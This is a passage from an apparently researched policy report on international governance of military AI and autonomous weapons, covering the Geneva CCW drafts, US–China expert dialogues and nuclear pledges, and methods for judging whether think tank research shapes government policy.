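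The September text makes the argument more relevant. On the chair's reading, a system counts as autonomous if it can operate autonomously, even if operators usually run it another way. A Patriot missile system in automatic mode would seem to qualify. States that own such systems would then want a rule on human control that their current practice already satisfies, and a vague reference to judgment would give them one.

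The argument is less useful for predicting what comes next. Air defenses mostly fire at missiles and aircraft, and a government could accept brief human supervision of them while demanding much more for a drone that searches for vehicles to attack near a town. A practice can also provoke opposition. Support for a treaty grew alongside the use of autonomous functions in war, which suggests that at least some governments saw that use as a warning.

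### Voluntary rules

Other governments have tried to agree on conduct without a treaty. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first REAIM summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in February 2026. Any state can endorse a summit's document, and no state can veto it.

No country can veto a declaration at these summits, but the summits can't make a large military take part, and support from the major powers has fallen. The United States and China both endorsed the statement from The Hague. The United States also endorsed the one from Seoul, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed its declaration, and neither power was among them.

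Research groups have had more direct responsibility in the summits than in the CCW talks. After the first summit, the Dutch government set up a Global Commission on military AI, with a think tank, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, as its secretariat. *Responsible by Design*, the commission's September 2025 report, recommends that armed forces consider law and ethics from the start of a system's development instead of checking at the end. A year later, governments at the CCW talks in Geneva removed the references to design and development from their own text.

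The Political Declaration of 2023, an American initiative, calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, training against automation bias and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most American allies but not China or Russia. The first version, from February 2023, also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed that provision before the relaunch that November, perhaps to attract more endorsements.

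The declaration has much in common with the chair's December 2025 draft, which also includes legal reviews, testing, training, deactivation and measures against automation bias. This suggests that the United States could accept these ideas, at least under President Biden. The declaration was voluntary and left the United States free to interpret them, whereas the Geneva draft could have become the basis for a treaty.

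The voluntary documents also cover military AI more broadly, including decision-support systems such as Maven, whereas the Geneva draft deals with weapons that act without an operator's intervention. SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to bring the two discussions together.

### How far research moved the talks

The argument that research influenced the talks rests mainly on the drafts. Without the ICRC's list of limits or Article 36's idea of control, delegates would still have had the laws of war, but those don't say how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. The documents show that outsiders proposed such details years before the chair did. Supporters of the argument can also point to the growing majority for a treaty. Forty-two states called the draft ready for negotiation in September 2025, and 76 supported negotiations a year later. In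 November, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

Those numbers don't all measure the same thing, and some of the 76 were not parties to the convention. Campaigners, rather than research groups, did most of the visible work of collecting support. The wars in Ukraine and Iran may have persuaded more governments than campaigners or research groups did.

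The history of the drafts supports the view that the major powers decided the outcome. Two large delegations removed many of the details in one night, and Russia then blocked a mandate to negotiate. No study presented in Geneva appears to have changed either government's position. In September 2025, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* described it as "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument. Both parts of the forecast came close to what happened 14 months later.

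Interests don't fully explain states' positions either, because states with similar stakes can disagree. France and Germany have large arms industries and still wanted to negotiate. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, joined the September consensus but said that the group's work should not become a step toward a treaty. Argument, legal tradition and public pressure may also have some influence.

This evidence suggests that research substantially influenced what the draft contained but had little influence on whether it would become law. Research groups helped states that wanted rules and lacked the staff to write them, but did not persuade the states that could block them. Austria argued in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week. It is unclear whether "elaborate" will mean much more than discussion, but the experts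 have until 2028, and anyone can still propose the missing clauses again from the longer versions of the text.

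## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

In an unofficial dialogue, experts and former officials from rival states discuss subjects their governments aren't ready to negotiate. Usually a research group on each side picks the participants, a foundation pays, and everyone agrees not to reveal who said what. Participants can't commit their governments to anything, but they can tell officials at home what the other side might accept. The best-documented example on military AI is the dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS began in October 2019. Some of its backers credit it with preparing the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

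### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

Members of the Brookings and CISS teams described the history of their talks in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traced the talks to a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached CISS's chair, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. According to the South China Morning Post, she led the talks with John Allen, the president of Brookings and a former commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan.

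The Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, the foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, paid for the meetings. The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that the teams published nothing for the first few years, which took some pressure off the conversation. He also thought dinners and side conversations built much of the trust.

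Several of the Americans had held senior government posts. Colin Kahl, who later led their team, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Ryan Hass and David Edelman had worked in government on related subjects. Xiao described a pool of 20 to 30 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every round. Any claim that the talks have influence depends on what each team tells its government, and public accounts give little detail about that.

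Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most useful results of the dialogue. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers will expect the rival to rush, and may cut corners to keep up. The memos showed that experts on both sides understood the dangers. It is less clear whether this slowed either military, since the PLA was inviting bids for targeting software in 2023 and 2024 and the Pentagon now wants new models within 30 days of release.

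### Shared games and separate glossaries

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution introduced wargames to the dialogue. She started with simple hypothetical cases and found that the experts were willing to discuss even nuclear weapons. Other scenarios covered disinformation and the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an accident from escalating.

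Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell whose system had failed. This helped players think about a shared danger, but it may also have made the games too easy, because in a real crisis each government would have to decide whether the other was lying about the accident. The two sides sometimes swapped the job of writing scenarios. Schneider learned something about Chinese fears from the Chinese team's choices, but she didn't tell the audience what those fears were.

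The teams also found early on that they used the same words differently. At their ninth round, in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions their governments' agencies had already published and did not try to write joint ones. Each team then published its own list in August. The Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), begins with weapons in general. The American list is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). At the dialogue's 12th round, the teams proposed 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary after that round, in March 2025, and another in January 2026.

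China Daily overstated the result by calling it a shared glossary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) objected that the two sides had never agreed on one, and that "meaningful human control" was missing from the American terminology. Dong Ting of CISS answered a similar concern by saying that the teams wanted to learn why their definitions differed. Two lists that state each side's definitions clearly may be more useful to a diplomat than a vague shared list. But Xiao's own model was more ambitious. It was the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of work.

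### What the two sides propose

The teams have published paired recommendations by American and Chinese authors. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings, divides an AI-powered crisis into four phases. First, a system fails or somebody uses it provocatively. The system then acts, its action causes harm, and the harmed country responds, perhaps with AI of its own. Sisson wants the two governments to agree first on how to rank the dangers, which they could do by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios or by how soon the technology will be ready. She concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

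Kahl's reply in the same publication is more practical. He suggests that the two militaries give notice of exercises with drone swarms, protect their official channels against faked audio and video, and require a human to authorize any use of weapons when their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime. He doubts that a verifiable treaty is feasible, because a drone with AI software looks much like one without it.

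The Chinese replies put more weight on politics. Sun Chenghao of CISS wrote that the human in the loop often gives only symbolic approval, so governments should have to show that human control is real. Xiao argued that the two countries must rebuild basic trust before such measures can work, and blamed American technology restrictions for much of the damage. Edelman disagrees about the need for trust, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) he describes a dialogue that rests on "mutual interest". If Xiao is right, progress has to wait until the whole relationship improves. Cold War history supports Edelman's view, since Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without trusting each other.

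In September 2026, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published two more proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both want to stop AI from attacking nuclear command systems without a human decision, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports. A person could still order such an attack, whereas Kahl had proposed that neither country use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command at all. Jiang also asked for a military hotline and a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy. The separate glossaries had not solved that problem. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they came out.

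### Scholars close to the state

Given CISS's ties to the state, its scholars are unlikely to publish proposals that Beijing firmly opposes. But they don't all agree, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains two different answers on official military talks. Sun advises against "rushing into substantive military dialogues". He would rather build on the 2024 nuclear principle by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it and later extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

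Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the same collection, wants the two governments to treat military AI as a core issue on a par with nuclear weapons. He proposes an incident channel in which the country where something went wrong would report only when it happened, which sector it affected, whether the signals might be fake and what it was doing to contain the problem, before any argument about blame. Qi also favors mutual pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, a longstanding Chinese position.

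The disagreement between Sun and Qi suggests that Chinese scholars have some freedom on questions where Beijing hasn't settled its policy. Their closeness to the state makes them less useful as independent analysts but helps Americans gauge what Beijing might accept. The former officials on the American team similarly help the Chinese gauge what Washington might accept.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

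Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the strongest claim for the dialogue, crediting five years of its discussions with laying the groundwork for the Biden–Xi statement. Forrest gave particular credit to the glossary. Kahl was more careful, saying that the two teams had found they agreed on the principle and were proud the presidents had endorsed it.

| Date | Unofficial dialogue | Governments |
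|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | China supports human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the UN; the US commission on AI urges Washington to seek a nuclear pledge from China and Russia |
| February 2023 | | The United States includes human control of nuclear decisions in its first draft declaration on military AI |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
| January 2024 | | Foreign minister Wang Yi and national security adviser Jake Sullivan discuss the first meeting |
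| February 2024 | Ninth round, in Munich | |
| April 5, 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams agree on human control of nuclear decisions | |
| May 14, 2024 | | Official AI talks in Geneva |
| August 30, 2024 | Glossaries published | |
| November 16, 2024 | | Biden and Xi issue their statement in Lima |

The order of events partly supports the claim. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published seven months before the Lima statement, said both teams believed humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons", so the participants didn't invent the agreement afterwards. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* also recommended the principle as an early win for official talks. The dates don't support Forrest's point about the glossary, at least for the experts, who had agreed on the principle before either list came out.

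The wording of the presidents' statement offers a little more support for the idea that the talks had influence. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that in Lima the presidents affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, while the American draft of 2023 also covered the actions that inform it and carry it out. The presidents' text was therefore closer to what the experts had agreed than to Washington's earlier proposal. But any two governments looking for a compromise might have cut the same part.

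Both countries also had reasons to agree apart from the dialogue. Human control was already US policy, and SIPRI (2026) notes that China had supported human control of some weapons at the UN in 2021. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Xi did not want to share that power with a machine. The statement also left both countries free to use AI in early warning and other systems that support a nuclear decision. Scharre and Depp had also argued publicly for such an agreement, so Brookings was not its only advocate outside government.

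Official talks ran alongside the unofficial ones. After the 2023 summit, Wang and Sullivan took up the planned talks in Bangkok (Sun and Liu 2024, *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*). The Geneva meeting covered AI risks and governance, especially the safety of advanced systems (Xu and Sun 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*). Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. If he is right, the Geneva talks probably did little to produce the statement. That makes it more plausible that the unofficial dialogue influenced it, though the ordinary diplomacy that precedes any summit could also have done so.

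The dialogue most plausibly helped by showing American officials in advance that China might accept the principle, which would have been useful because Washington had wanted such a promise for some time without getting it. But the people who credit the dialogue took part in it, paid for it or work at the institution that ran it. An account from an official, especially a Chinese official, who prepared the Lima summit would be much better evidence. Qi claims that unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

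### Other channels and the case against talking

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, at meetings arranged by the Shaikh Group, a mediation organization. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, have been more public. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Both sets of talks are mainly about the safety of advanced AI and only touch on military use.

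In technical talks, unlike discussions of treaty terms, experts might reveal how capable their country's systems are or teach the other side how to build better ones. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* recommends safer subjects, such as lessons from assessing risks before a model's release. Yet learning about the other side is also part of the appeal of talks. The former US officials in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) value official talks for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

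A more basic objection is that unofficial talks let governments look cooperative without giving anything up. A government can send a message through scholars and disown it if the answer is unwelcome. Edelman accepts the description but considers it an advantage, because governments can explore ideas while keeping "total deniability". He adds that officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion on a single problem. Hass says that progress is uneven and that some rounds seem to achieve nothing.

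These are good reasons to hold the talks, but they don't fully answer the objection. A government could let its scholars meet for years without changing anything about its weapons. The dialogue's supporters can point to the Lima statement, but it required very little of either government. CNAS's Stokes and Remler (2026) argue for official talks on different grounds, saying the United States would look responsible even if China only made speeches. That would help American diplomacy, but it wouldn't make an accident less likely.

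A more practical problem with the proposed hotline is that Chinese officials may not answer it in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins points out that they refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the leadership has chosen a response, which may take days. An AI incident could leave only minutes to respond. Qi's narrow list of facts might help, but only if Chinese leaders let junior officers send it without asking first.

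### Official talks in 2025 and 2026

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams met in Munich on February 13 and 14, 2025, and had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026. Official contact resumed more slowly. Sun writes that after Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would cooperate on AI. They agreed to restart official AI talks in Beijing in May 2026.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of trade consultations. Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence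 Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) adds that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification, so they are not arms control.

A program on Chinese state television, 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), relayed a CNN report that the US military had prepared to board a merchant ship after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the intelligence just in time. The program also quoted Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, who understood that the incident channel was already working and that the two sides had agreed on it in principle in May. If he is right, Jiang's hotline proposal in September came too late to have inspired the channel.

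Researchers hoped for modest results from the November talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called for regular meetings and a way to discuss cross-border incidents. Chan stressed the need for a "green light from the top in China", which unofficial talks can't supply. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it too early for arms control because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data.

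The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the new dialogue was to cover alerts about serious incidents and methods of testing AI. Bessent also expected the two sides to discuss how to keep the technology under the control of human judgment. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

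Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. On November 20, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bessent counted this among the trip's main achievements. Searches up to early December found no Chinese confirmation of the pledge, and no confirmation that the new dialogue's November session had taken place. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

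If Bessent's account is right, military AI is back on the presidents' agenda, but there is no public evidence that officials are negotiating limits on its use. The published plans for the dialogue don't mention a role for either country's armed forces. The Shenzhen pledge covers far more decisions than the Lima statement but sets a weaker requirement, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

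## Measuring whether research changes policy

Most claims that research changed policy, including those about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, come from people with a stake in them. Social scientists have looked for more neutral evidence by surveying officials and counting citations in government documents. These methods can show that officials read and value research, but they can't easily show that a decision would have been different without it.

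### What officials say they use

In 2011 Avey and Desch, two scholars at the University of Notre Dame, tried to contact 915 people who had worked on national security policy under Bill Clinton or either President Bush. *2011 Policymaker Survey* (2013) reports that 234 of them, about 25 percent, completed the questionnaire. They had spent an average of 24 years in government, and 44 percent had held posts that require Senate confirmation. Avey and Desch published an article on the results in 2014.

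*Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* (Avey, Desch, Parajon and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a larger survey from 2017 and 2018 that added trade and development officials. TRIP, the research project at the College of William & Mary that ran the survey, received answers from 625 people who had served under Bill Clinton, George W. Bush or Barack Obama. TRIP's summary of the results (2018) gives no response rate.

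The table shows the share of respondents who called each type of research very useful to policymakers.

| Type of research | 2011 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Area studies (with ethnography in the later survey) | 66% | 48% |
| Contemporary case studies | 60% | 53% |
| Historical case studies | 54% | 40% |
| Policy analysis | 53% | 64% |
| Survey research | Not asked | 38% |
| Quantitative analysis | 18% | 36% |
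| Experiments | Not asked | 11% |
| Formal models | 4% | 10% |

Quantitative work looks twice as popular in the later survey, but this may only reflect who answered. *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?* reports important differences between national security officials and the other two groups. Experiments, the method behind the automation bias studies, ranked near the bottom. Wargames weren't on either list, although one respondent in 2011 volunteered the Naval War College's global wargames as an example of useful research.

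In the later survey, 42 percent of officials called think tank reports very important in their jobs, compared with 70 percent for classified reports, 63 percent for newspapers and magazines, and 19 percent for scholarly journal articles. Another 53 percent called think tank reports somewhat important, and the combined 95 percent was the highest for any source.

Officials often receive research secondhand. In a 2011 survey, 156 officials knew about population-centric counterinsurgency, the theory that armies beat insurgents mainly by protecting civilians. Of these, 82 percent had read about it in opinion pieces and 72 percent had heard about it from colleagues, but only 40 percent had read books on it. About two-thirds said the theory influenced their work. An official who learns of an idea this way may not know who first proposed it, and so can't credit that person in a survey.

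In the later survey, 56 percent of respondents called lack of time a very significant obstacle to their colleagues' use of academic work. When Avey and Desch asked for an example of research that wasn't useful, one official wrote, "Any research papers that exceed 10-15 pages."

In an experiment, TRIP also asked officials whether it would affect their view of a policy if a certain share of international relations experts thought the policy would benefit the United States. When the share was 52 percent, 27 percent of officials said they would be more likely to support the policy. When it was 93 percent, 77 percent said so. Because TRIP assigned the shares at random, this is good evidence that agreement among experts matters to officials. But the officials were predicting their reactions to a policy they knew nothing else about.

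All of these answers come from people who chose to take part, and people who like research are probably more willing to answer questions about it. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) describes a third survey, which went to 3,579 officials and drew 291 responses, or 8 percent. About 29 percent of those who answered a question about other jobs had worked at a think tank or private foundation. If the 2017–18 sample was similar, some officials who rated think tank reports were judging the work of former employers.

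In the 2017–18 survey, about 80 percent of officials also thought it at least somewhat important to seek out academic research "to provide external support for policy". A study can be useful for that purpose without changing anyone's mind.

### Think tank staff and professors

Research and policy may also agree because similar people produce both. *What Do Think Tanks Think?* (2022) compares the foreign policy views of think tank staff with those of international relations professors. Between October 2018 and January 2019, a survey firm emailed 868 professors and 823 analysts at 20 prominent American think tanks, including CNAS, CSIS, RAND, Brookings and Carnegie.

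The researchers used a standard scale of "militant internationalism", which measures willingness to use military force abroad. Think tank staff scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than professors. If scores follow a bell curve, the average think tank staff member was more hawkish than about two-thirds of professors. The gap fell to 0.27 once the researchers took political ideology into account. Thirty-six percent of think tank staff were in favor of a possible war with Iran, compared with 14 percent of professors.

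The researchers favor self-selection as the explanation. They argue that hawkish people care more about influencing policy and therefore seek jobs close to power. Think tank staff rated the importance of influencing policy at 4.0 out of 5, and professors rated it 2.8. Professors who had worked for the federal government were more than half a standard deviation more hawkish than those who hadn't. Younger think tank staff were no less hawkish than older ones, which suggests that the job doesn't gradually change people's views.

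The main rival explanation they tested was that think tanks hire hawks for their expertise. They found little support for it, since think tank staff were much less likely than professors to have a doctorate, and staff who called themselves experts on a region were no more hawkish about it than their colleagues. But think tanks could also hire hawks because they or their donors like hawks' opinions, the "perspective filtering" that Egeland and Pelopidas described in research on nuclear weapons. A survey of current staff can't easily separate this from self-selection, because in both cases new staff arrive with their views already formed.

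Either explanation weakens the case that a report influenced a policy it agrees with, because hawkish people may have written both. It is unclear how far this applies to military AI. An analyst's support for military force in general may not predict their views on autonomous weapons, and the sample didn't include CSET, which opened just as the survey ended.

### Counting citations

Citation counts don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. Overton, the best-known database of policy citations, collects documents from governments, think tanks and international organizations and uses software to find their references. The software matches academic references against Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and other references against Overton's collection.

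Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined the 17.5 million documents in Overton in June 2025. Only 4.7 percent of government documents cited any scholarly work, compared with 31 percent of think tank documents, and 7.4 percent of government documents cited another policy document, the category that includes think tank reports. Murat and colleagues suggest that officials may use little research, or may consult it without citing it. Overton also misses many references in Chinese and Japanese, so it would be a poor way to find out whether the Chinese government uses CISS's work.

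Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, used Overton to map about two million American documents from 1998 to 2021. Among policy documents that drew on published science, federal, state and city bodies cited those from think tanks more often than those from any other kind of organization. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. It seems more likely that politicians were finding support for views they already held than that think tanks were changing those views, though each party may also learn from the groups it trusts.

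Nobody appears to have published a count for military AI alone. The nearest category in the study is "conflicts, war and peace". In most subjects, think tanks that cited more science also received more citations from other think tanks, but Kim and colleagues found no clear link in this category. Groups without a strong ideology were cited more, and one of the study's models implies that they received more than three times as many citations as comparable right-leaning groups, with a wide margin of error. These figures measure a group's standing among other think tanks, which may be very different from its standing at the Pentagon. The data also end before the chip controls of October 2022 and the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

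Szomszor and Adie (2022) give health, economics, social care and the environment as examples of fields where the Overton database holds enough citations for this kind of analysis. Their examples do not include defense, and the omission is unlikely to reflect bias against the database, since Adie works for Overton.

Secrecy makes influence especially hard to measure in defense. Officials rated classified reports above every other source, and a public database can't index those. Research can also shape a public document without being cited. Scharre and Horowitz worked on Directive 3000.09 as officials, so their part in it would add nothing to a citation count for CNAS or the University of Pennsylvania. Counts can also overstate influence, because they treat a hostile citation like a friendly one. Senator Cruz quoted a RAND paper while attacking RAND, and that kind of mention raises a citation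 score.

### CSET's account of its own impact

Research groups claim more direct influence in their own impact reports than surveys or citation counts show. In its annual report for 2025, CSET says its Applications team was "directly informing the Pentagon's policies and adoption of AI", but it names no policy. It makes a more specific claim about its biotechnology team, which it says briefed its findings to a national commission on biotechnology, among others, and directly informed the commission's final recommendations. An outsider could check this by comparing the dates of the briefings with the commission's drafts, if both became public.

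The report mostly lists activities. Of its 16 highlights for the year, two are testimony to Congress and two are news about CSET's leadership. The other 12 are conferences, workshops, talks and an appearance in a television documentary. Two pages contain press quotes from CSET staff, and the report also mentions the staff's regular briefings.

Some briefings and press coverage are probably necessary, since officials can't act on advice that never reaches them. But an official may ignore a briefing, or may have asked for it to help defend a decision. The number of briefings also depends on how many staff a group has and how much attention its subject gets. In a year when a new AI model alarmed Congress, CSET could give twice as many briefings without persuading anyone. Press mentions are even weaker evidence of influence, because a reporter may just need a quotation by the end of the day.

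Owen Daniels of CSET comes close to claiming influence in one of the press quotations. He finds parts of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promising in light of recommendations CSET had made to the government. He doesn't say that CSET's advice led to those parts, and to show that it did, he would need to know what the administration had planned before receiving it.

### Three groups and one rule

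An invented example shows the difficulty. In January, an office in a defense agency drafts a rule requiring every targeting system to log its recommendations, and tells nobody outside the agency. In March, a think tank publishes a report that calls for such logs. A university center recommends them to Congress in April, and a third group briefs the office's director in May. The agency issues the rule in September.

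Although the agency would have issued a rule without them, all three groups can truthfully tell their donors that they recommended the measure and that the agency then adopted it. The think tank also gains a citation if the rule mentions its report. The director, if surveyed, may sincerely say that the briefing was very useful.

The groups may still have changed something. Suppose the January draft required the agency to keep logs for 30 days, and the director extended this to five years because of the briefing. The third group would have influenced how long the agency must keep logs, but not the decision to require them. The testimony might also have stopped a rival office from blocking the rule. To claim influence carefully, a researcher has to state what changed and what would have happened otherwise.

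Asking what would have happened without one group can also be too strict a test. If the agency had instead had no plan, and advice from any one of the three groups would have persuaded it, removing one group would not have stopped the rule. Each group would seem to have had no effect, although together they caused the rule. A donor who judged each grant this way would wrongly conclude that all three were wasted.

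### What would count as good evidence

Some kinds of evidence would be much harder to explain away:

- Drafting records that show a clause entering the text after research reached the drafters. In the invented example, the January draft would show at once that the groups didn't originate the rule.
- A dated change of position, in which an agency or legislator on record against an idea adopts it soon after seeing the research, and no war, election or scandal offers a better explanation.
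- Interviews with officials who had opposed the idea. They have less reason than a group's friends to exaggerate its role, though they may prefer to credit their own judgment.
- Comparisons with similar offices that didn't receive the research. A group could offer a briefing to half the congressional offices on a list, chosen at random, and see whether their members later asked different questions or proposed different amendments.

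Few of the records needed to trace research's influence on military AI policy are public. The 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09 are available, but the drafts in between are not, and most White House records on the chip controls are still closed. The Geneva talks are easier to study because several versions of the chair's text are public, although the last changes were made in private.

### Company experts as rival advisers

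Independent researchers could lose influence if officials turned to companies for advice. Companies build military AI systems, know how they work and can demonstrate them to generals. CSET's researchers, by contrast, relied partly on product advertising when writing their advice to commanders.

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) explains why governments depend on company experts and struggle to control them. Strict control can make companies less inventive, but loose control may let them neglect what the military needs or let their technology reach a rival state. Johansen and Kruck argue that rapid technological change pushes governments toward light rules, while rivalry with other powers pushes them toward tighter control. They trace American policy on autonomous weapons through four stages: joint work with companies, light regulation,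 attempts to build expertise inside government, and strict regulation.

Their theory is about control over the companies that develop the technology. It doesn't address whether company experts displace independent ones as advisers, and no other study appears to have tested this. Strict regulation could even create more work for independent researchers, because a government that writes rules for companies needs some advice from people who don't work for them.

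There are some signs that think tanks compete with industry for influence on policy. Technology executives held several seats on the national commission on AI, and Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center found that leaders of AI companies increasingly help shape Pentagon policy. In the 2022 survey, 62 percent of officials had worked in the private sector, about twice the share who had worked at a think tank or foundation. But that figure covers every kind of business and doesn't show a trend. The two groups also overlap. The Quincy Institute points out that some researchers hold posts at a think tank and a company at the same time.

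Officials may want different things from think tanks and companies. In the 2017–18 survey, 52 percent of respondents thought it very important to seek out academic research for an outside perspective, compared with 40 percent for technical expertise. A company will usually know more than a think tank about its own targeting software, but it can't offer an outside perspective on that software.

Public records of congressional hearings on military AI could provide a first test of whether companies are displacing research groups as advisers. Researchers could count the witnesses from each in every year since about 2015. A falling share for research groups wouldn't prove that officials had stopped listening to them, because most advice is private, but it would supply some of the evidence of displacement that is now lacking.
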